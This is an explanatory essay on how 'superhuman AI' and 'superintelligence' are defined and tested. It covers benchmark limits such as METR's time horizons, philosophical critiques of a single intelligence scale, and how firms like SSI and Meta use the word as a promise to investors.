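Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as achieving AGI, and rates an example from each as low, partial or high on five criteria. The criteria are whether the definition can be turned into a test, requires breadth, specifies how far the system must act on its own, specifies the standard or group for comparison, and keeps the same threshold over time.

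The family of definitions closest to everyday talk of superhuman AI is "performance superiority", in which a system qualifies by matching or exceeding human performance across cognitive tasks. It scores low on comparison group because it leaves "human" unspecified, so a speaker can choose the most convenient group without saying so. It also scores low on breadth, autonomy and stability, and partial on testability, because the claim can be measured only once someone fills in details the definition leaves out. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would probably score better on breadth, because it covers "virtually all domains of interest", but it also leaves "human" unspecified.

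The scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues gets high marks for testability, breadth and its comparison group. "Levels of AGI" gets high marks for breadth and its treatment of autonomy, but only partial marks for testability and its comparison group. None of the five families gets high marks on every criterion.

Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the common argument that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. On the paper's evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could pass if beating the adult at a chosen set of tasks was enough, but it failed if the system had to match the adult across all ten abilities, even though the phrase "well-educated adult" was the same in both cases.

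A single author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the marks, and according to the paper, nobody else has yet tested whether other people would give the same marks. The difference between a "partial" and a "high" therefore deserves little weight. The finding about "human" is more solid, since any reader can check whether the definition specifies which humans.

A definition's marks also depend on what it is used for. Aguilera Briones judged how well each definition would settle public disputes, and accepts that someone who wants an early warning should tolerate more false alarms. This is a fair limit on the whole case for putting tests first, because "This machine may soon outwit us" can be a good reason to take precautions even if nobody has agreed on how to measure outwitting.

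### An invented example: the superhuman programmer

Suppose a company announces that its AI is a superhuman programmer, and a customer wants a version of the claim that could turn out to be false. They agree that an auditor will draw 200 tasks at random from a large collection of real requests for software changes. For each task, the auditor hires a different professional who ranked in the top tenth of programmers in an earlier trial. The professional and the AI get the same instructions, the same tools and one working day. A panel of experienced reviewers then chooses the version they would rather use, without knowing which one the AI wrote. The AI passes if the 95% confidence interval for its share of wins is entirely above 50%.

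The reviewers prefer the AI's version in 120 of the 200 tasks, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side gives an interval of about 53% to 67%, so the AI passes. If the two sides were equal, the AI would win 120 or more tasks only about three times in a thousand.

The customer now knows that on requests like these, with a day to work, reviewers prefer the AI's work to a top-decile professional's more often than not. The result would not have confirmed a promised win rate of at least 60%, because the true rate could easily be 55%.

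An AI could pass this test and still be worse than the best programmer. A win rate of 60% corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 points. Suppose the world's best programmer would win 75% of the time against the same professionals, which is a lead of about 190 points. If reviewers' choices follow the Elo formula, they would prefer the AI's work to the best programmer's only about a third of the time. Whether the AI counts as "superhuman" therefore depends on whether the word means "better than nearly all professionals" or "better than everyone".

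The 60% also doesn't show how the AI won. It might be slightly better at every kind of task, so that reviewers often can't tell the difference. Or it might be far better at 60% of the tasks and far worse at the rest, in which case the customer should use it for some jobs but not others. The 80 losing programs might be slightly clumsy, or they might delete the customer's records. A hidden fault might not appear until the software had run for a year, long after the reviewers had voted for it. And success with programs that take a day to write is poor evidence that the AI could write one that takes a team three years.

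The choice of humans also affects the statistics. If the auditor had hired 20 professionals to do ten tasks each, one weak professional could give the AI several wins. With a correlation of only 0.1 between results against the same person, the interval would widen to about 51% to 69%, and the AI would only just pass.

### Where the tests run out

The programmer test works because professionals can do the tasks and reviewers can judge the results. Critics of the tests-first view reply that neither condition holds for abilities far beyond human level. People can write a test for a machine that is as good as they are, but a machine that far surpasses them will get full marks on every test they know how to write. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building superintelligence, describes it as able to perform intellectual feats that no human or group of humans can, and calls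 it "by definition unpredictable by us". If that is right, writing the tests in advance would require people to foresee abilities they can't foresee.

The best-known measure of AI progress has already reached its upper limit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit, and METR could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. In June, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but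 said they were not robust.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length, including some that the model fails. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon is somewhere beyond them, and any exact figure is largely guesswork. METR could add longer tasks, but they are expensive. If 100 tasks each took a skilled person a month, and three people attempted each one, METR would have to pay for 48,000 hours of work, about 25 years full-time for one person.

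Even a longer set of tasks wouldn't settle whether a model was superhuman. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a one-month horizon would mean that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a month. When the AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast its Automated Coder milestone, it concluded that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite one would. It now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers' work. One forecaster estimates that the speed-up is about twofold today and would be about twentyfold at the milestone.

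The layoff question in the Automated Coder's definition doesn't require a test, because a company can answer it no matter how far the AI surpasses its engineers. But the company's answer reflects price as well as ability, since it might prefer a million cheap, mediocre programs to a few hundred excellent ones.

### How far tests can reach

Defenders of tests also answer, more generally, that people can often check work they couldn't have done. A machine might write a thousand-page proof that no mathematician could have devised, but a simple program can still verify each step if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. An engineer who can't follow the design of a new battery can charge it and see how long it lasts.

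This answer covers some tasks that people can't do at all. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might have skills humans lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from huge amounts of data, or communicating with animals. All three can be tested. The person whose thoughts the machine decodes can say whether it got them right. Its predictions can be checked against what happens. If it claims to know which call makes a troop of monkeys look up for an eagle, a biologist can play the call and watch.

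The ceiling is also less of a problem for "superhuman" than for "greatly exceeds". If the reviewers had preferred the AI's program in all 200 tasks, the test would have shown that the AI was better than the professionals at those tasks, but not whether it was twice as good or a hundred times as good. Measuring the size of the lead requires harder tasks, or a chain of intermediate opponents like the one that connects chess engines to grandmasters. Morris and colleagues already want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

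These answers work badly where the only measure of success is human approval. In *AI and Legal Argumentation*, Eliot (2020) applies a scale of autonomy levels to AI that argues legal cases, and also collects doubts about what makes a legal argument good. He quotes one scholar who holds that legal reasoning is measured by how persuasive it is, because there is no established truth to compare it with. Another listed pairs of opposite rules for interpreting statutes, all of them respectable. For example, a lawyer can argue that a statute can't go beyond its text, or that a court may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose.

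A tester could still count how often judges side with the AI against leading barristers, and the result would be as definite as a chess score. But an AI that won nine cases out of ten might be better at law or only better at making weak arguments sound strong. Checking whether higher courts later overturned the rulings would help a little, though the AI's arguments might persuade those judges too.

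## The case that no single scale runs past human ability

An AI that beats leading barristers in court might still be very bad at calming a frightened client or noticing a forged signature. A tester can score each of these skills separately, but calling the AI "smarter than a barrister" requires combining the scores. Some critics think there is no correct way to combine them, because intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine could have more of.

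The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale. He complains that people picture it like loudness, rising from small animals to geniuses and then to AI. If that were right, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, but nobody has a measurement that does this. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet it is unintelligent in most other ways. Kelly thinks every mind is a similar mix of abilities, and that AI will add new mixes that are "extra-human" without being above us.

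He concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept", but he doesn't stick to this. He writes that machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but that no single machine beats an average person at all of them, and he expects the same of AI. He is therefore predicting that no AI will be better than people at everything, which can be true or false only if "better than people at everything" means something.

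Kelly bases the prediction on the claim that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. This seems right, but a superhuman AI only has to beat people. A decathlete loses to the best sprinters but still outruns nearly everyone. The trade-off would keep AI below us at something only if AI ran into it before reaching human level, and Kelly gives no evidence that it would. He ends by admitting that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

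### What the weights do

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They see no non-arbitrary way to sort the enormous number of possible goals and environments into types and weight each type. Any formula for an overall score will therefore have an about equally plausible rival that gives the same system a very different score.

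Suppose people score 100 in each of mathematics, writing and practical planning, and an AI scores 150, 140 and 60. Whether the AI is smarter than people depends on the formula used to combine the scores.

| Method of combining the scores | AI's overall score (humans: 100) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 117 |
| Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with most on planning | 77 |
| Equal weights, after splitting planning into three skills at 60 each | 94 |
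| Harmonic mean, which punishes low scores | 98 |

Splitting planning into three skills matters because the result of equal weighting, which sounds neutral, depends on how someone has divided up the abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider a suggestion to stop brilliance at one thing from making up for incompetence at another, and the harmonic mean is one way to do that.

Their argument shows that the score is arbitrary, but whether the AI comes out ahead may be less so. With non-negative weights that add up to 1, the AI's lead over people is 50 times the weight on mathematics, plus 40 times the weight on writing, minus 40 times the weight on planning. If planning has weight p, the lead is at least 40(1 − 2p), so the AI is ahead whenever planning gets less than half the weight. People who disagree about the exact weights could still agree that the AI is superhuman overall, as long as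 they all give planning less than half.

A system is superhuman under every weighting of abilities only if it outperforms humans on each one. Otherwise, a critic can choose a weighting under which it isn't superhuman by putting nearly all the weight on the ability where it does worst compared with humans.

### Intelligence for what?

The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He argued that a mind can therefore be intelligent only for some set of problems, and that human minds specialise in the problems of being human.

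*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, so people's results on a range of athletic tests would be correlated, and scientists could summarise each person's results with one fitness score. But a high score wouldn't mean that someone could handle any physical task, since nobody can live unaided at the bottom of the ocean or on Venus. Psychologists similarly summarise intelligence tests with the "g factor", a statistical measure of what people's scores on different tests have in common. The tests include only tasks that people can do, so the g factor can't show how general human intelligence is.

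Chollet gives examples of how specialised human abilities are. People find it very hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or reason about shapes in four dimensions. They are surprisingly good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, over a stated range of tasks and allowing for how different the tasks are from anything it has met before. This definition does not rule out superhuman AI. Chollet sees no reason why human efficiency should be the maximum, and he accepts that a system could learn more efficiently than people over the same tasks or a wider range. He rejects an absolute scale like Legg and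 Hutter's universal intelligence, but he would accept the claim that an AI was more intelligent than people if the range of tasks was stated.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He pointed out that the theorem counts every possible problem equally, including vast numbers of problems in which the past is no guide to the future. In our world the past is a guide to the future, so some methods of learning are more general than others in a useful sense.

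He illustrated this with coins. One program always assigns heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the probability of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. Over 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the inflexible program guesses about 730 correctly and Laplace's rule about 729, because it needs a few flips to detect the bias. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the inflexible program gets about 70 right and Laplace's rule about 929. Neither program is better with both coins, but the inflexible one would have the better weighted total only if the 73% coin counted roughly 800 times as much as the other.

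People are more general than Laplace's rule, since they would notice that a coin was alternating between heads and tails. Above people, Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that can learn any pattern a short program could generate. This gives "more general than a human" a clear meaning without a list of feats. But no ordinary computer could run Solomonoff induction, and the coin example doesn't show whether any machine people could build would be as far above us as we are above Laplace's rule.

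By 2019 Chollet had also acknowledged that the theorem's "every possible problem" is nothing like the problems our universe presents. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about how far human abilities reach. Yudkowsky is impressed that we can walk on the Moon and an octopus can't, while Chollet is impressed by how many conceivable tasks we are bad at, and both could be right.

### Power instead of intelligence

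If the word "intelligence" causes the trouble, it may be better to discuss something else. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power, where power is the ability to change the world. They think people should care about power rather than capability, and that a very capable AI need not have much power.

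Narayanan and Kapoor think games have misled people's intuitions. In a few hours, AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human, starting with little more than the rules. It could play itself as fast as its computers allowed, and losing a game had no consequences. They compare this with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop of practice and better data but took more than two decades, because crashes are expensive and each round of practice had to be safe. They expect slow progress in other work where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the results, and they doubt that AI will greatly outdo trained people at forecasting or persuasion.

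The distinction between capability and power is useful. A chess engine has superhuman capability but no power, and a mediocre official can have a great deal of power. Someone worried about losing control of AI should want to know what it could change, and exam scores don't measure that. But power is a poor replacement for intelligence in a definition of "superhuman", because it depends on what people let the system do. The same program can become powerful when someone gives it a bank account. Power also doesn't fit on a single scale, since it isn't clear, for example, whether a central bank or an army has more of it.

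It is also unclear how far Yudkowsky's view differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's. Yudkowsky remarks that, from a chimpanzee's point of view, a human is well described as an intelligence with almost supernatural power to shape its surroundings. He also says that somebody in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people today. Five centuries of accumulated knowledge and equipment separate us from them, so this example fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

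A defender could reply that somebody had to discover the physics, and that an AI that made such discoveries faster would gain the resulting power. Kelly calls the hope that intelligence alone can speed up discovery "thinkism". He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

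### Measuring how fast a system learns

In February 2026, a group that includes Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, proposed to keep the word "superhuman" and drop the word "general". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree with Chollet that humans are specialised. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who is bad at chess by the standards of a computer. (Chess, at least, does have a scale that runs well past human ability.)

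Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough, and that we can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They define superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. An SAI doesn't need to be good at everything at once, and they expect that the best system for protein folding will not be the one that does laundry. They reject "human-level" benchmarks as a distraction, since a system that improves by playing against itself can surpass human performance without imitating it.

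Measuring how fast a system learns has an advantage over testing it on a fixed list of tasks, because developers can train a system for any list they have seen or write the answers into it. Chollet notes that, given unlimited examples, a program could master any video game just by looking up the most similar situation in its records. That program would do poorly on a test of learning unfamiliar tasks.

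But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the results. Suppose system X learns a new board game in 2 hours and learns to run a laboratory robot in 100 days, while system Y takes 10 hours and 50 days. X is five times as fast at the game, and Y is twice as fast at the robot. If the tester adds up the times, Y wins easily. If the tester averages the ratios with a geometric mean, X wins. The choice of tasks matters too, since a tester who chose only board games would conclude from AlphaZero that machines learn in hours, while one who chose only driving would conclude from self-driving cars that they take decades.

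Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined "utility" or said how to decide which tasks are important. They leave this to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. That seems doubtful, because in their abstract the system must exceed humans at anything "important" that we can do, whereas the formal definition covers "any task", and a system might meet one standard and fail the other. They also fault OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. But testing whether a system could learn any human task would require a set at least as large.

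A tester still needs a human baseline to tell whether a system has adapted well enough to "exceed humans". Learning speed is also hard to interpret without knowing what the system started with. A system that has read every book on beekeeping will learn to keep bees faster than one that hasn't, which is why Chollet insists on allowing for prior knowledge and experience.

The choice of tasks can narrow even a careful test of learning. Chollet designed his own ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory, but Aguilera Briones warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. SAI therefore moves the problem to the choice of tasks. But it also replaces "what can the system do?" with "what could it learn to do, and how soon?", which may be a better question about systems that keep changing.

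### A system that leads on everything

If one thing is better than another in every respect, we can rank them without deciding how much each respect counts. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs several different skills, including running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than the blogger who wrote the reply, because they beat him at each skill. A machine could be smarter than humans in the same way, even if intelligence has a hundred dimensions.

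This answers Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless. It also supports Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which doesn't mention a single scale. To exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest", a system has to outperform them domain by domain, and the results don't have to be combined into one score. The argument against a single scale is a stronger objection to looser phrases such as "ten times smarter than us".

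A reader of the Princeton post objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but may not understand the components of intelligence as well. A defender can only claim a lead on the abilities someone has thought to list. The reply also doesn't cover a system that leads on 80 abilities out of 100. Princeton CITP accepts this, and expects machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single moment when they become smarter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that AI will probably go on combining superhuman abilities with blunders that few people would make, because it is built so differently from us.

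### Do the scores rise together?

Even if there are many separate abilities, a model that is strong in one might tend to be strong in the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is a sensible summary only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Researchers can test this by measuring the correlations between benchmarks across many models, much as psychologists found the g factor by correlating people's scores on different mental tests.

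A strong correlation between benchmarks would justify a summary score, but the score would miss some differences between models. If every pair of ten benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7, the best single score would account for (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10, or 73%, of the variation between models. The other 27% would be differences in what the models were good at. Some of the correlation might also arise because newer models tend to be larger and to train on more data, which could improve unrelated abilities at the same time.

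More importantly, a scale that ranks AI models may have no place for people. Imagine three models that score 70, 80 and 95 in mathematics and 30, 40 and 55 on visual puzzles. They are easy to rank because each beats the one before at both. A person who scores 60 in mathematics and 85 on the puzzles is worse than all three at mathematics and better than all three at the puzzles, so the ranking doesn't show whether the best model is smarter than the person. Similarly, a fitness score that works well for Chollet's athletes would be no use for comparing them with a horse.

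The common factor does, however, support the prediction that if the models' scores keep rising together, a later model might score 99 and 90 and beat the person at both. The human mixture of strengths would then affect how long the machine took to lead on everything, but wouldn't prevent it. How likely this is depends on whether the weakest abilities rise with the rest. One ability can lag far behind, as GPT-5 showed by scoring zero for storing new memories and full marks for two other abilities.

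### Faster, copied and tireless

Bostrom's speed superintelligence needs only greater speed, not new abilities. An AI that thought exactly as well as a good scientist, but ten times as fast and without rest, would do 1,680 hours' worth of thinking in a 168-hour week, or 42 ordinary working weeks. A thousand copies would do about 800 years of full-time work every week. In any test with a tight time limit, the AI would beat the scientist on every ability, so its superiority would not depend on how the abilities were weighted.

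Kelly's point about experiments limits how much this would achieve. Suppose a project needs two years of thought and then three years of clinical trials. One copy of the AI could do the thinking in about two and a half weeks, but the project would still take just over three years. A two-year project in pure mathematics, which needs no trials, would take it about two and a half weeks in total.

People disagree about whether such a system would be more intelligent than the scientist or only better equipped. On the second view, it is like a crane, which lifts more than a person can but still only lifts. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes a similar distinction between improving a person's mind and giving them a useful tool. Someone with a calculator gets the right answer to a long multiplication, but it is natural to say that the calculator did the mathematics and the person is no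 better at it than before.

This distinction is harder to apply to a computer. We can usually tell a person from the calculator they are using by looking, but an AI's speed and memory are part of the system that does the thinking. Psychologists count speed and working memory among human mental abilities. If being quicker makes one person more intelligent than another, it is odd to call speed equipment in a machine.

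Comparing the machine with scientists who have as much total working time could help resolve the dispute. If a team of scientists with 800 years of working time between them could match a week's output from the thousand copies, more people or more time would close the gap. If no number of scientists could solve the same problems in any amount of time, the machine would have some advantage besides speed and numbers. The result would not matter to a patient who needs the drug this year, but it would matter to a government deciding whether to hire more scientists or build the machine.

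## The case that the term works mainly as a promise

Governments and investors have to decide whether to pay for a superhuman machine long before anyone can compare one with a team of scientists. Until then, they have little to go on except what its builders say. People who hold the fourth position think this explains most uses of "superhuman AI" and "superintelligence". A speaker who uses these words about a future system is usually asking for something, such as money, staff, patience or a change in the law, and can get it without specifying the system.

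On this view, we can learn more about the term from what people do after hearing it than from any definition. Calling the term a promise doesn't imply that its users are lying, since people can believe the promises they make.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a technology direct money, work and policy before the technology exists. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of research on the subject. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has shown that it is useful.

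The sociologist Harro van Lente worked out how this happens, first alone and then with Arie Rip. One of his examples in *Promising technology* (1993) is the worldwide race to build high-definition television. His central claim is that people convert promises into requirements. A few researchers or companies announce an opportunity, which attracts allies and some money. The allies then make plans that assume the technology will arrive. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe this as a move from a diffuse picture of the future to funded projects with targets.

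Once enough people have made such plans, the technology looks necessary. *The past futures of TS promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) adds that a shared promise lets many people coordinate their work around the same future. A television manufacturer might privately doubt that viewers want sharper pictures, but if all its rivals are developing them, staying out could ruin it. So it invests too, which gives everyone else another reason to take the promise seriously.

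If the technology disappoints, its supporters revise the promise. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that they usually blame a shortage of resources: too little money, too much legislation, or a society that wasn't ready. Each excuse is also an argument for more money or fewer rules next time. Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes researchers as buffeted between hype and disappointment.

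A precise promise can also work this way. The usual example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies and their suppliers adopted it as a target, which helped make it true. But anyone could check the industry's progress by counting components, and nobody can make a similar check for "superintelligence".

### Why vagueness helps

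A laboratory might want money from a health ministry, an army and a chain of shops. The ministry hopes for new drugs, the army for better codebreaking, and the shops for cheaper customer service. All three can support a promise of "superintelligence". If the laboratory instead promised to halve the time it takes to find a new antibiotic, the army and the shops would have no reason to pay, and the ministry would know when the laboratory had failed.

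*Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology, found that open-ended promises are powerful in policy discussions but can make the technology itself less likely to appear. In both fields it examined, large-area electronics and drug delivery, companies were reluctant to invest in anything concrete because nobody had said what customers would want, and each company waited for the others to move first.

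AI companies have spent enormous sums on data centres, possibly because data centres are useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, can use the same computers to choose advertisements. This helps explain why the companies have invested despite the vagueness of the promise, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of the spending is due to the promise.

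### Billions before a product

OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The next year, SSI was raising about $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, up from $5 billion a few months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. The company had about 20 employees and a 223-word mission statement, and said it would release no product until it had built superintelligence.

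In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. SSI still had no product and had given no public demonstration. Accounts of its funding differ. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that SSI had raised over $3 billion before Nvidia's investment, whereas Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia, which implies only about $2 billion from earlier investors. On either account, investors supplied billions of dollars before SSI had anything to sell.

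The company's name is a promise that the system will be safe and superintelligent, but it doesn't specify anything the system will do. Sutskever said more in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, after the $2 billion round. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argued that today's models generalise much less well than people do. He also accepted Patel's description of superintelligence as a mind that could learn to do any job, rather than one that already knows how. That is a real capability, close to the "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that LeCun's group proposed, but Sutskever proposed no test for it.

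Investors had reasons to fund SSI besides the word "superintelligence". The Wall Street Journal's sources named Sutskever himself as the main attraction. Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), so it may have had a much more definite idea than the public of what it was buying. Globes adds that SSI will probably return the money to Nvidia by buying its processors.

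Investors could also have valued SSI highly while thinking it would almost certainly fail to deliver the superintelligence it promised. If success would make the company worth $3.2 trillion and failure would make it worthless, a 1% chance of success would justify a $32 billion valuation, ignoring the years of waiting. Investors need some idea of how much success would be worth, but they don't need to agree on what the machine would do.

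### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved all the company's AI work into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* reports that this followed a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. Meta was reportedly offering some researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

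A month later, Zuckerberg published a letter, which SVDaily reprinted in *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), saying that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would give everyone a personal one. It would know its owner deeply, use devices such as glasses to see and hear what they did, and help them achieve their goals, have adventures and be a better friend. It would also help discover things "that aren't imaginable today". His only evidence was that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves slowly, and he gave no figures.

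The Hungarian news site 444 noted in *Zuckerberg* (2025) that Mark Zuckerberg hadn't said exactly what he meant by superintelligence. According to Banker's *Meta инвестира милиарди в самоуки AI модели и ново поколение умни очила* (2025), he told investors that Meta wanted to build something "fundamentally smarter" than people, which would therefore have to learn by improving itself. Outlook India quotes him defining superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way".

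An AI would have to do far more to meet the definition than to fulfil the promise in the letter. An assistant that remembered birthdays and suggested when to phone a lonely friend could help its owner be a better friend, but it wouldn't surpass human intelligence in every way. If Meta sold a good assistant, Zuckerberg could claim to have kept his promise, while a critic could cite the definition to argue that he had broken it.

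By autumn 2026, Zuckerberg was using "superintelligence" for something more ordinary. He named no superhuman ability in a post quoted in indy100's *Mark Zuckerberg ripped for copying word Trump promoted*. He wrote that superintelligence would create opportunities for people and businesses, and then announced Meta Enterprise Platform, a new line of business to help companies use AI.

### "Arriving" and "arrived"

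On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. He was much more specific than Zuckerberg had been. In the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he mentioned coding that AI had "nearly solved", powerful hacking abilities and models that could carry out tasks on their own. He expected AI to contribute more than people to progress in nearly every field, and to automate AI research, which he considered much less demanding than the mathematics models had just done.

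He was referring to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he had found a proof with help from the company's AI, Claude. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that the work had passed several important computer checks, and that independent mathematicians consulted by Scientific American thought it almost certainly valid. If it is valid, the proof is something no person had managed alone, though that doesn't show how much of it was Claude's.

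The post is harder to test where Wang describes what is still missing. He wrote that the gaps between today's models and ones that greatly surpass humanity in every field "are no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". If a model designed a factory that didn't work, Wang could say that it lacked know-how about factories or hadn't run enough experiments, and still call it intelligent enough. This resembles the excuses that Pesch describes, because no failure would count against the intelligence itself. Wang also concedes a good deal to Kelly and to Narayanan and Kapoor, who stressed how slow experiments and practical experience are.

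Wang also worried about controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people in every field. That phrase has no clear meaning unless intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

On the same day, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint reported in *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, thought there was no risk of it coming. All three had heard the same news, and more facts about the proof might not resolve their disagreement because, as Outlook India notes, there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence.

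OpenAI's leaders have had a similar disagreement about AGI. In September 2026, its president Greg Brockman suggested that the release of GPT-6 Astra had begun the AGI era. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that a few days earlier, its chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been tempted to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". But in December Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he expected the models to help discover new science and to let individuals build things that once took a team several years. The second prediction can be tested if someone names the project and the team.

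### Who used the word to investors

Third-quarter earnings calls in autumn 2026 provided a rough test of whether executives' language follows their systems' abilities. Zuckerberg and Musk said "super intelligence" where they would once have said "AI", about a month after President Trump ordered US agencies to make the same change. The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* lists which executives used which term, citing a CNBC report.

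Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, so differences in the capability of the companies' systems don't easily explain the split. Differences in marketing, or in how closely each company wanted to align itself with the White House, fit better.

SpaceX uses the term in its accounts, where "Super Intelligence" is the name of a business segment. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips* reports that the segment rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok, and that its revenue of $7.6 billion overtook that of the satellite internet service Starlink. A customer who rents those computers to predict the weather adds to "Super Intelligence" revenue, whether or not any machine is smarter than a person.

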